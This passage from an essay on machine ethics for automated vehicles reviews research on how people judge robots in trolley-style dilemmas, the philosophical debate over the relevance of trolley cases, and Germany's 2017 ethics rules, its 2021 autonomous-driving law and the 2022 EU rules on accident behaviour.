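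The sample was enormous but not representative. Participants chose to visit the website, and those who gave personal details were disproportionately young, male and well educated. The survey also forced them to choose a victim. When Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, offered the option of treating both sides equally, most people chose it for features such as age and sex. The survey may therefore have recorded which kind of discrimination people disliked least rather than what they wanted a car to do.

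Participants also knew exactly who would die in each scenario. A robot in an unanticipated situation has only uncertain predictions, and the survey does not show how people would weigh a 10% chance of one injury against a 2% chance of a worse one.

### Blaming robots for doing nothing

In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues studied how people judge a machine after it has made a choice. Participants read about a runaway train in a mine that would kill four miners unless a repairman or a repair robot redirected it towards a single miner. They expected the robot more than the human to sacrifice the one miner, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so.

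In 2016, Malle and colleagues reported that the pattern appeared when pictures showed a mechanical-looking robot but not when they showed a humanoid one. That year, Takanori Komatsu reported that Japanese students applied the same moral norms to humans and robots.

*People's Judgments of Humans and Robots in a Classic Moral Dilemma* (2025), by Malle, Scheutz, Komatsu and colleagues, reports a much larger set of tests, with 13 studies and 7,670 participants in the United States and Japan. Participants had broadly similar views of what humans and robots should do. The clearest difference was that they blamed humans less than robots for declining to sacrifice one person to save several. The researchers suggest that people sympathise with a human who faces an impossible choice but not with a robot, though their evidence for this explanation was mixed.

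This is a problem for makers who choose stopping because they expect it to attract less criticism. People in these studies blamed humans less for doing nothing than for acting, but they blamed robots more than humans for doing nothing. However, the studies measured blame, not whether the decision was right, and the robot in the mine could predict that four people would die if it did nothing. People might blame a robot less if it stopped because it couldn't predict what would happen.

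### The argument over trolley cases

Some philosophers think designers should pay much less attention to trolleys. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, identify three differences between a trolley case and the programming of a car:

- In a trolley case, one person decides on the spot and considers only a few facts. Many people share in the decision about a car, and they make it in advance with a wide range of considerations in view.
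- The trolley case leaves out moral and legal responsibility, which a car maker has to consider.
- The outcomes in a trolley case are certain, while a car deals with risks and with situations nobody fully understands.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, adds that such dilemmas are likely to be very rare, and that the car would need enough control to determine who is hit but too little to avoid the crash. He thinks ordinary driving raises more important questions, such as how fast to approach a crossing when something blocks the view. Every car in a fleet meets these situations many times a day, and how it handles them affects how often emergencies arise. He also argues that trolley cases treat a partly political problem as a private moral choice, since people who disagree about ethics have to share the same roads.

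The Cruise crash supports his emphasis on ordinary driving, because a policy of slowing for pedestrians in a crossing would have mattered more than any rule for choosing between victims.

Keeling (2020), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that trolley cases were never meant to forecast accidents. A simplified case can isolate one moral factor, much as a laboratory experiment isolates one physical variable, and both can be informative even if their conditions never occur in practice. Designers can then ask how a principle drawn from such a case applies when there is risk. Even if a car's software contains no explicit moral rules, its designers choose the objectives that determine how it distributes risk, and they need reasons for those choices.

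Both sides have a point, and they are partly answering different questions. The trolley cases help designers notice what they have overlooked, such as whether a robot would be using somebody as a means or moving an existing threat. The cases are much less useful for setting numbers, because nothing in Foot or Thomson determines whether harm the robot does should count 1.2 times or three times as much as harm it allows. They also do not help a robot that has failed to detect Y, since the person at the switch always knows how many people are on each track.

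### Germany's rules

Germany was one of the first countries to turn this debate into official guidance. In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry and chaired by a former constitutional judge, Udo Di Fabio, published 20 rules for automated and connected driving. In line with Marcus's view, the rules start by requiring designers to prevent critical situations from arising.

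If an accident is unavoidable, the commission puts human life first. A car may damage property or hurt an animal to prevent injury to a person. It must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, so it cannot follow the preference of Moral Machine respondents for sparing the young. It also must not offset victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

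The commission refused to set a standard rule for genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. It said these decisions depend on the situation and on the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it, so nobody can program them in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. A human driver who killed one person to save several would act unlawfully but might not be culpable. The commission thought that a court's judgement of such a driver, made afterwards with all the circumstances in view, could not easily be turned into a general rule written beforehand.

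German constitutional law had a precedent. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground.

Without a standard, a car in a dilemma will still brake, swerve or carry on. The commission's position therefore limits what the state endorses more than what cars do. The rules also leave some tension between reducing the number of injuries, which may be acceptable as a general aim, and offsetting victims, which is forbidden. A policy that lowers everyone's risk in advance counts as reducing injuries, but in a particular accident it can look like offsetting victims.

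Germany adopted part of this approach in its 2021 law on autonomous driving. The law requires a car's accident-avoidance system to be designed to prevent and reduce harm, and to give human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. If the car cannot avoid endangering human life, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The law doesn't specify whether the system should minimise the number of people endangered.

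The European Union's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles include a similar ban on weighing personal characteristics. They also prohibit a car from ranking the lives of people outside it below those of its occupants. This would constrain the weights in a planner like the one from Munich, but the maker could still choose among many ways of distributing risk.

The commission also wanted a car to reach a "safe condition" on its own in an emergency, and called for a common definition of the term. The 2021 law calls its version the risk-minimal condition and sets a stricter aim than J3016 does, requiring the greatest possible safety for other road users and third parties, with due regard to the traffic situation.
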